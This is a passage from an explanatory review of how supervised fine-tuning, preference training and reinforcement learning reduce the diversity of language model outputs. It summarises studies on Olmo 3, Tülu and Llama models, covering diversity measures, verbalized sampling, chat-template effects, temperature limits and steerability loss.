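The losses also differed by task, which the average doesn't show. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced variety mainly on summaries, maths and code prediction. On stories, contested questions and user requests, SFT caused most of the loss in both lines, and DPO removed at most 11 points. At least in Olmo 3, then, preference training is not the main reason 16 stories from one prompt resemble each other.

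DPO sometimes increased variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then cut it to 0.078, a drop equal to 37 per cent of the base model's variety on the task. In the Think line, the same kind of reinforcement learning slightly raised variety on average.

The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety on average, partly because their training changed them less. A GPT-4.1-mini judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, as it would if the two were equally good. It chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's about 97 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning alone also narrowed outputs considerably on some tasks. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost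 nearly half their variety.

The temperature setting does not explain the losses in variety. The base model's average embedding distance was 0.368 at its recommended settings and 0.323 at temperature 0.6, so running every model at 0.6 slightly understates how much variety training removed.

### More words for fewer ideas

Variety in meaning fell much further than variety in wording. On average, embedding distance dropped from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of a possible 16. On contested questions, wording became more varied even as meaning became less so. In the Think line, the wording score (EAD) rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. Stories showed the same pattern, so measuring only wording would have suggested that training made these answers more varied.

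Wording became more varied in some cases but less varied in others. For the Think line, variety in wording fell from 0.67 to 0.59 on one set of news summaries and from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K, where answers tend to follow a fixed format.

### Why SFT can narrow outputs or widen them

The Instruct line's SFT figure of −38 is the net effect of two rounds of SFT. The first produced the Think SFT checkpoint, which kept only 38 per cent of the base model's variety. The second started from that checkpoint and brought variety back up to 62 per cent of the base model's level.

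The SFT objective allows both. Let q(y) be the share of example answers of type y for a given prompt. SFT minimises the average of −log p(y) over the examples, which equals

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p),

where H(q) is the entropy of the examples and p is the model. Training cannot change H(q), and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals q. The best possible SFT model therefore gives each type of answer as often as the examples do. If 70 per cent of the example résumés are for marketing jobs and 30 per cent are for nursing jobs, so are 70 and 30 per cent of the model's. The optimum of preference training, by contrast, can be much narrower than the raters' own preferences.

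Experiments by Skobelev and colleagues support this account of SFT. The researchers fine-tuned models on survey answers and on computer programs, and compared the variety of the models' outputs with that of the target data. Fine-tuning brought the variety closer to the target, both for models that had been too uniform and for those that had been too varied.

SFT on narrow data should therefore produce a narrow model. The Think line learned from only two teachers, and Karouzos and colleagues think this explains its steep loss. They recommend that developers who value variety collect examples from several different models. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this idea more directly in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* and found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the collapse. The Olmo 3 evidence is only a correlation, because the two lines differ in their starting checkpoints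 and the form of their answers as well as in the number of teachers.

The stage-by-stage comparison shows when Olmo 3 lost variety, but part of the cause may be how other companies trained its teacher models. DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models behind much of the Instruct data had been through preference training themselves. If that training narrowed their answers, Olmo 3 would inherit the loss by imitating them, and the loss would appear in the comparison at the SFT stage.

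The DPO results also cannot show whether human raters' liking for familiar text reduces variety, because Olmo 3's preference pairs come largely from rules of thumb and AI judges. Kirk and colleagues' summaries are better evidence on that point, since their reward model learned from human comparisons.

### Switching off the reasoning

Think models write out reasoning before each answer, and this format might itself make the answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the three Think checkpoints an empty reasoning section, so they answered immediately. In the ordinary runs, the researchers removed the reasoning text before measuring diversity, so the comparison covers only final answers.

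They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights. Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summaries:

| Embedding distance | Base model | Think | Think, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
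| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested questions | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

Switching off the reasoning closed 84 per cent of the gap in variety to the base model on Reddit posts and 69 per cent on CNN/DailyMail. The extra variety may not be worth having, because the share of the model's summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98 to 50 per cent on CNN/DailyMail and from 38 to 13 per cent on Reddit posts. Developers had not trained the model to answer without reasoning, so some of the new variety probably consists of new mistakes.

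The conclusion is well supported for stories and contested questions. On both, the Instruct model, which never writes out its reasoning, also produced outputs about as narrow as Think's.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that stops making mistakes loses variety, because a problem can usually be answered wrongly in more ways than correctly. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers themselves, using six tasks with checkable results. They measured the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, for example, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, or about 70 per cent of the drop among all answers.

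The paper's summary figures for the share of real narrowing are 83 per cent for IFEval (instructions with formal constraints, such as a word limit), 57 to 64 per cent for maths, 38 per cent for MBPP (short programming tasks) and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval (another set of programming tasks). Applying the GSM8K calculation to the finished Think model gives higher shares, about 95 per cent for IFEval and 65 per cent for MBPP, but the order of the tasks is the same. Much of the variety lost in code consisted of errors, while most of the variety lost on IFEval consisted of acceptable answers.

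These shares probably understate the narrowing. The second measurement includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. If a base model is often wrong, its average covers mostly easy prompts, on which correct answers may be more alike. The finished model's average also includes harder prompts.

Narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, but Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93 per cent. Think had less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning off and an RL-Zero model trained on maths were each right about 49 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

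*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious loss during SFT on reasoning tasks. The models became more accurate on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. Olmo 3 had no such loss on algebra, where the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 76 per cent in the base model to 79 per cent after the Think line's SFT. SFT can therefore narrow a model's answers without reducing the number of problems it can solve, but it sometimes reduces that number too.

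These Olmo 3 results all come from 7-billion-parameter models, and larger models may behave differently. In Kirk and colleagues' OPT experiments, per-input diversity changed little with model size, except for a further drop in the largest RLHF model. But *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also finds that SFT often reduces variety in meaning, and it reports that the trade-off between following instructions and keeping that variety gets worse as models grow. If so, SFT may remove a larger share of the variety in today's biggest models than it did in Olmo 3.

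## Variety among good answers and variety among people

Less diverse outputs are not necessarily worse. A base model asked ten times for a résumé might write three résumés, five forum posts and two pages of repeated headings, and most diversity measures would rate that set as more diverse than ten competent résumés. In Olmo 3, much of the variety that post-training removed from code consisted of errors, but in some other tasks most of the variety it removed consisted of acceptable answers.

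Whether the loss of variety matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants several drafts to choose from needs variety among usable answers. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs answers that vary the way people's do, including answers that few raters would call the best. A model can provide one kind of variety without the other.

### Counting only usable answers

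Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure for the first standard. They call it effective semantic diversity, meaning diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. In its simplest form, for K answers to one prompt:

effective semantic diversity = (number of different meanings among the valid answers) / K

Suppose a base model writes ten texts, of which three are usable résumés for three different jobs, and scores 0.3. A preference-trained model writes ten usable résumés that cover five jobs in total and scores 0.5. The trained model scores higher even though it repeats jobs and the base model's usable résumés are all for different ones.

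The main test used computer programs, which can be evaluated without a human or AI judge. The researchers took 108 competitive programming problems and deleted the question from each, leaving only the input format and an example, so the model could write any function. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and produced an output. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test.

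The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes each, along with post-trained versions from Meta and the Tülu project. The table compares the Tülu models with their SFT versions using effect sizes (Cohen's d), which express differences in standard deviations. A positive figure means the later model scored higher.

| Measure | DPO compared with SFT | Reinforcement learning compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|
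| Share of valid programs | 0.51 | 3.19 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39 | 2.49 |
| Variety in wording (EAD) | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 |

Ordinary measures therefore show a loss of diversity, while effective semantic diversity increases entirely because the models produce more valid programs. When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, the effect of reinforcement learning changed from +2.49 to −3.12, so valid programs from the reinforcement learning models repeated each other more than those from the SFT models.

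The result is also weaker evidence about preference training than it seems. The gain from DPO was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The clear gain came from the models with a further round of reinforcement learning, which in Tülu 3 rewards checkable answers rather than preferences.

### Does the threshold decide the result?

For stories, Shypula and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of validity with a sliding scale. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and each pair scored

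quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity).

The paper's main analysis reports a large gain from preference training on 100 story prompts, but its raw scores do not show one. The score rose from SFT to DPO in only 6 of 12 comparisons, and the average was 16.9 out of 100 for both. It rose from SFT to reinforcement learning in 4 of 9. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, prompted without examples, show why the gain disappears:

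| Model | Quality | Diversity | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56 | 60 | 18.0 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 68 | 57 | 22.8 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 90 | 25 | 17.9 |
| Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning | 92 | 21 | 16.0 |

Quality enters the formula twice, so the rise from 68 to 90 multiplies the score by about 1.7. But the fall in diversity from 57 to 25 multiplies it by about 0.4, which more than cancels the gain.

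The researchers then tried both the sliding scale and a fixed cut-off of 0.5 on smaller sets of ten prompts. Preference-trained models did somewhat better than SFT models on stories and argumentative essays, with effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.6. On brainstorming, the effect was 0.15 with the sliding scale and −0.02 with the cut-off. So the comparison with SFT depends on the task and on how heavily quality is weighted.

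The comparison with base models is more robust. Post-trained models had more effective diversity on average for every task and threshold. However, in the raw story scores, Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models scored below their base models at both sizes and with all three prompt formats.

The comparison also depends on the number of samples. If the preference-trained model in the résumé example writes résumés for only five jobs, it scores 0.05 on 100 samples. The base model would have about 30 usable résumés, and if they were all different it would still score 0.3. A developer who can discard failures automatically, for example by running each program, may therefore get more from the base model, though a user who has to read every draft probably would not.

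### Tasks that call for unpredictability

For some tasks the right amount of variety is known exactly, so nobody has to choose a quality threshold. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the Llama 3.1 base models and four post-trained versions of each for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were not perfectly even, but the post-trained models' answers were at least about ten times further from an even spread. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, which was already the base models' most common answer. Of the post-trained versions, the SFT model was the closest to even.

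More variety is not always better on this task. When the researchers asked for ten random numbers at once, the post-trained models usually avoided repeating any. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and the base models' sequences did too. At 70 billion parameters, the full Tülu model's numbers were more evenly spread overall than the base model's, but avoiding repeats made its later numbers partly predictable.

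West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven places to hide. The opponent was a program that could see the probability of each of the model's moves and countered the likeliest one. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
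| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tülu | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The Tülu DPO model starts from the Tülu SFT model, so these results show the effect of each stage separately. Both stages made the models more predictable in every case. SFT had the larger effect in the hiding game (52 and 45 points, compared with 32 and 36 for DPO), and DPO had the larger effect in rock-paper-scissors. This may matter little in practice, because a model with access to a random number generator can use that instead.

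The same paper includes a small poetry contest between the 70-billion-parameter base model and two fully post-trained ones. Crowd workers compared pairs of four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per model on each topic. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant poem and wrote the preferred poem on only one topic. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If preference data for poems follow the same pattern, training on them would do little to reward originality. The contest did not include the SFT or DPO models, and it measured the originality of individual poems, not the variety of a set.

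*NoveltyBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), covers both usefulness and human variety. Its prompts invite many answers, such as a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die (quoted in *Creative Preference Optimization*, 2025). The benchmark sorts a model's answers into groups that people would regard as equivalent and counts the groups. Its quality score is based on a hypothetical user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p. If p is 0.8, the user reaches a fifth answer 41 per cent of the time, so later answers count for less.

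All 20 leading models in the study produced significantly less diverse outputs than human writers, and larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones in the same family. These results do not establish which stage of training caused the shortfall.

### Individuals and populations

A population's answers can vary because its members differ from each other or because each member answers inconsistently. Many diversity measures cannot distinguish the two. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate them using tasks that psychologists had already given to people.

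In one task, people saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with it, then did so again in a second round. For each word, the researchers compare two distances, both based on how different colours look to the eye. One is the distance between a person's own two choices, and the other is the average distance between the choices of different people. The diversity score is the average, over people, of

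| own distance − distance between people | / √2.

If someone's own choices are 10 units apart and different people's choices are 30 units apart, that person contributes (30 − 10)/√2, or about 14. The average for people was 15.8. The formula takes an absolute value for each person, so random inconsistency also raises the score somewhat.

Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people with each model, either by raising the temperature or by putting a different text before the question. Some of these texts described a person by race, gender, home town, age and occupation. No model came near the human score under any setting. Unrelated or scrambled Wikipedia sentences increased variety more than the descriptions of people did.

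The second task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering model then estimated the probability that the respondents held more than one concept of a finch. People averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most models scored well below people, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Yet two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real ones, so the models' answers varied without forming consistent points of view.

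The study compared five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models, each with an "aligned" and a "non-aligned" member, to measure the effect of preference training. Alignment lowered the diversity score on the colour task by about 0.5 and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.08. Both effects were statistically significant but small compared with the gap between models and people. The Gemma models, however, showed no consistent drop.

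The pairs isolate the effect of preference training better than a comparison of chat and base models would, because four of the five non-aligned models had already been through instruction tuning. But only two pairs compare a model with a version that received further preference training: OpenChat with Starling, and Tülu 2 with its DPO version. OpenChat had already been through a form of reinforcement learning, and Tülu 2 gave so many invalid answers on the colour task that the researchers excluded it. In the other pairs, the supervised training also differs. Four of the five aligned models learned from AI judgments, so the study provides little evidence about the tastes of human raters.

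### Essays written with a model's help

A model can also reduce the variety of what people write. For *Does writing with language models reduce content diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write essays with help from a language model. According to Shypula and colleagues' summary, essays written with an RLHF model were less diverse on embedding-based measures than those written with a base model.

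This is more direct evidence of a social effect than a test of the model's own text would be, because people wrote the essays and could reject the suggestions. It does not isolate the effect of preference training, though, because the feedback-trained model, InstructGPT, had also been through SFT. Its suggestions may also have been more useful than the base model's, giving writers more reason to accept them. The essays could then have become more alike just because the model contributed more of the text.

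### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models converge on similar answers, so people who use different models see less variety than they would if each model narrowed towards a different answer. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail.

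When a single model answered the same request several times, the average cosine similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between answers from different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases, and two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor for time, most models compared time to a river.

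Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities lack a suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but they are a poor baseline because they share neither a topic nor a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains after this correction.

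The time metaphor was also a favourable example for showing convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models on 12 topics, and answers about time were among the least varied. A river appeared in 80 per cent of the 750 answers about time, though some answers listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, the effective number of metaphors (of order 1) was only 1.86. Both studies found strong concentration for time, so the dispute is mostly about how general the convergence is. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and if most people would also choose a river, the models may not be much less varied than a group of people.

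*Artificial Hivemind* cannot show how much of the similarity comes from preference training, because it compares models with each other, not with their own earlier checkpoints. Jiang and colleagues call the causes unclear and suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output. Preference training could also contribute, because if base models learn similar probabilities from similar text and raters everywhere lean towards familiar answers, separate companies would push their models towards the same answer. But SFT on text from the same few teacher models would have a similar effect.

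### Matching the variety of a population

A language model's answers can be about as varied as people's. Skobelev and colleagues compared four instruction-tuned models with respondents to three large opinion surveys: two American surveys and the multinational World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the survey's answers. Three of the models had median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, which means their effective number of answers was roughly a third to two thirds of the human number. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios of 0.99 to 1.10, close to the human level.

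On programming problems, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from wrong answers.

Fine-tuning on human data moved the ratios towards 1, and on the surveys all four models stayed within 10 per cent of the human level after training on about 3,000 answers or more. Very small amounts of data could move the ratio away from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. Fine-tuning also brought how often the models gave each answer much closer to how often people gave it.

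Skobelev and colleagues prove that this has to happen if fine-tuning succeeds. Let p be the distribution of human answers, q the model's distribution and C the collision probability. Then

| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL(p ‖ q).

If SFT reduces this divergence to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

This does not refute the argument that the preference objective concentrates outputs, because preference training aims at a different distribution. Let p\* be the optimum of the preference objective. The gap between a trained model and people then has two parts:

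C(q) − C(p) = [ C(q) − C(p\*) ] + [ C(p\*) − C(p) ]

The first part reflects imperfect training, and more data can shrink it. The second part comes from the objective, so it remains even with unlimited data. In SFT on human answers, the optimum is p, so the second part is zero.

In the earlier example, raters split 60/40 between two answers that the reference model gives equally often. Suppose people's own answers split the same way. Two people then agree 52 per cent of the time. Two answers from an SFT model trained on enough examples agree equally often, so its collision ratio is 1. At β = 0.1, two answers from the optimal preference-trained model agree about 97 per cent of the time, so its ratio is about 1.9. Collecting more comparisons would not lower that ratio, because it would only measure the 60/40 split more precisely.

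## Whether the missing variety is lost or only hidden

A model that writes ten marketing résumés in a row may still write a good nursing résumé when a user asks for one. In that case, training has narrowed only the model's default, meaning its output when the prompt leaves the choice open. The loss is more serious if the model writes a marketing résumé even when the user asks for a nursing one. Dierking and colleagues call the narrow default "default collapse" and the weaker response to instructions "steerability loss". Steerability is how well a model adopts a perspective or style when told to, and a model with a very narrow default can still be fully steerable.

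Most experiments on mode collapse sample many answers to one fixed prompt, so they measure only the model's default behavior. To test whether other answers are still available, researchers can change the prompt without changing the model's weights. If the variety returns at similar quality, it was only hidden. A prompt that asks for a nurse's résumé is an easy test, because the user has supplied the alternative. A request for five different résumés is harder, because the model has to come up with the jobs itself. If only further training brings the alternatives back, the result is ambiguous, because that training could have uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

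### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues proposed it alongside their estimate of typicality bias. They tell the model to give five possible responses with numeric probabilities, sampled at random from the full distribution. The user can read all five, or software can draw one according to the stated probabilities. The instruction can also limit the model to responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.10. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more variety.

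The method should work even if a model has collapsed completely. Such a model always gives the most typical joke when asked for one joke about coffee. When asked for five, it gives the most typical list of five, which will usually contain different jokes because lists in ordinary text seldom repeat an item. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities goes further, because the most typical response then describes how common each answer is in the pretraining data. To check this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Direct prompts mostly produced California and Texas, while the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in an open pretraining corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12).

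The gains varied by task:

- **Poems, stories and jokes:** diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of direct prompting, and scores from human evaluators rose by 25.7 per cent. The method recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity.
- **Simulated conversations about giving to charity:** the amounts that the simulated people donated were much closer to those that real people gave.
- **Synthetic maths problems:** the problems were more varied, and models trained on them did better at maths.

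Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they asked for too many answers in one call, so they split large requests over several calls. On poems, the best balance of quality and diversity came from variants that had the model reason first or continue over several turns. Among models from the same developer, larger ones gained more than smaller ones.

Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both kinds of list on questions with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers a model covered when it could give up to 100 answers. The original verbalized sampling prompt is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

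| Model | Where the request appeared | List only | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | user's message | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B | system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | user's message | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four cases and hurt in the fourth. Moving the request from the system prompt to the user's message made a larger difference in most cases. These results cast doubt on the need for probabilities. They still support the broader claim that the alternatives remain available, since a plain list recovered over 90 per cent of them.

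### How much the chat template contributes

Part of the narrowing depends on the markers that surround the user's message. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five post-trained models the same requests with the full chat template and as bare text. They sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts at a temperature of 1. The table gives the embedding distance between answers for two story tasks:

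| Model | Stories from a premise: template | Bare text | Short everyday stories: template | Bare text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Across nine tasks, models gave more varied answers to bare text than to prompts in the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the template was hiding variety that the models could still produce. The effect also appeared in the Tülu model, which had been through SFT but not preference training. A model can therefore learn from SFT alone to answer more uniformly when the template is present.

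The comparison does not include the base models, so it does not show how much of the lost variety returns. Some of the extra variety may be useless, because a chat model without its template can continue the request as if it were a document instead of answering it. In Olmo 3, switching off the reasoning before each answer brought back little variety in stories, so not every change of format restores much of it.

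Yun and colleagues also tried intermediate formats. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or with plain labels for the user and assistant, recovered only part of the variety. So did asking for creativity while keeping the template. For one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for creativity raised the distance between stories written from a premise from 0.33 to 0.34, while removing the template raised it to 0.48. For book recommendations, asking for creativity reduced variety, lowering the entropy of the recommended titles from 2.15 to 0.95.

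To measure the loss of quality, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Tülu 3's SFT examples. Without the template, it solved 24 per cent of the GSM8K maths problems instead of 39 per cent and did worse on AlpacaEval, although its score on a set of programming tasks rose from 16 to 30 per cent. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same examples without any chat markers, solved 44 per cent of the maths problems and did better on AlpacaEval than the model with the template. Its stories from the same premise also varied more, with a distance of 0.53 compared with 0.42. Much of the loss of quality therefore seems to come from using a different format from the one in training. However, this second copy scored only 13 per cent on the programming tasks.

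### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Even if a model can list the alternatives in one reply, it may not spread them across separate replies. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, then called it 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time, and switched to B every time when they swapped the percentages. When the target was an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, more than 94 per cent of calls gave the same number.

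The same model did well when it had to give 20 answers in one list or state the probabilities. Jang and colleagues measure the error by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Always answering A when the target is 70/30 gives a distance of (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Averaged over five targets, the distance was 0.52 for separate calls and 0.03 for both lists and stated probabilities.

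The model wrote nearly the same well-proportioned list in each of ten calls, with the 20 items in almost identical order (a rank correlation of at least 0.96). Users who each asked for a list would therefore get varied items but nearly the same list as one another, at least on these simple tasks. To give each user a different answer, software would have to make the random choice.

Reasoning did not solve the problem. One prompt had the model draw a number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number up to 0.7 meant A. The numbers the model wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so its answer was always A.

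Newer models differ widely in how closely they match a target distribution. An even spread from 1 to 5 would give each number about 20 per cent of the output. When that was the target, the most common answer made up 46 per cent of GPT-5.4's output, 61 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's and all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

In these tests the prompt already contained the target, so describing it required little more than copying. A test on 100 opinion questions from Pew, an American polling organisation, is better evidence that the model has learned how opinions vary. Researchers who simulate surveys usually describe a different person in each call and pool the answers. With 100 such descriptions, GPT-4o's pooled answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real results. When Jang and colleagues asked it for the distribution of answers instead, the distance was 0.22. Matching the descriptions to the people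 who had answered each question did not bring the pooled answers closer to the real results.

For 57 per cent of the pairs of person and question tested repeatedly, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. A real person might also repeat the same answer, so this is not a fault in itself. But each description of a person gave only six facts, such as age, income and party, and people who share those facts often disagree.

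Changing the prompt recovered some of this disagreement. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the description from call to call, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only the spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. The model's gaps between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, which suggests that the new variety was not just noise. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a similar benefit from varying the language in which a model reasons. Answers pooled across several languages were more diverse and covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

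Base models spread their answers across calls better, though still not well. In OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the developers of Olmo 3, the average distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. DPO added about as much error as SFT. The base model saw three worked examples and the later models did not, which could have distorted the comparison between the base model and SFT. But when Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually blended the SFT weights into the base model, the distance rose by nearly the same amount.

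### Why temperature cannot repair this

Before the software draws a token, the model gives every possible token a score called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature. If token A's logit is g higher than token B's, A is exp(g/T) times as likely as B.

For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's gap g was 14.75. At temperature T = 1, B would appear about once in 2.5 million calls. At T = 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows, it would appear about once in 1,600. A 70/30 split requires g/T to equal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17.

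At such a temperature, the output would no longer be limited to A and B. Suppose 10,000 other tokens have scores 30 below A's. At T = 17, each would be about 17 per cent as likely as A, so together they would be about 1,700 times as likely as A. Software could exclude these tokens, but no single temperature would suit every target. A target of 50, 30 and 20 per cent had a gap of 3.75 between the scores of the top two answers and would need a temperature of about 7. A skewed target with five answers would need at least 56.

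The instruction widened the gap between A and B, which was 6.5 when the prompt didn't mention 70 and 30 per cent. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model interprets the instruction as calling for a single answer. Temperature can only flatten the resulting probabilities, so it cannot restore the proportions in the instruction.

Higher temperatures do add variety when the gaps are small, as they often are in stories. Even there, Yun and colleagues found that raising the temperature helped much less with the chat template than without it.

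Jang and colleagues expect a lasting solution to require a change in training, such as rewarding groups of samples instead of single answers. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the dataset of contested questions with the same name, trains models so that users can steer them to produce varied samples. In maths and code, it preserved diversity during later reinforcement learning and avoided the collapse that followed ordinary SFT.

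### When training makes the other side hard to reach

The evidence for a real loss comes from models that Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained towards one side of a question. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the plans open. The two answers to each dilemma represent opposite ends of one of six cultural values, including individualism and attitudes to authority. For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, using only multiple-choice questions. Developers usually train deployed models with many aims in mind, so the size of the losses in this experiment does not apply to those models.

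The researchers then tested the models on new questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose each side when told to take it. It counted as recognised only if the model could pick out the answer that matched a description of each side. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1:

| Share of questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
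|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

DPO and RLHF also reduced steerability, and for DPO the loss depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty, β. At all four values of β, GPT-4.1 mini defaulted to the trained side on nearly every question after DPO. But it remained steerable on more than 80 per cent of questions at β = 2, compared with less than 25 per cent at β = 0.05. With a strong penalty, DPO can therefore narrow a model's default while preserving most of its ability to take the other side.

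Llama came to favour the trained side even when the preference labels were mixed. In the RLHF runs with the weakest penalty, it chose that side on 92 per cent of questions when all the labels favoured that side and on 93 per cent when only three quarters did. With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70 per cent.

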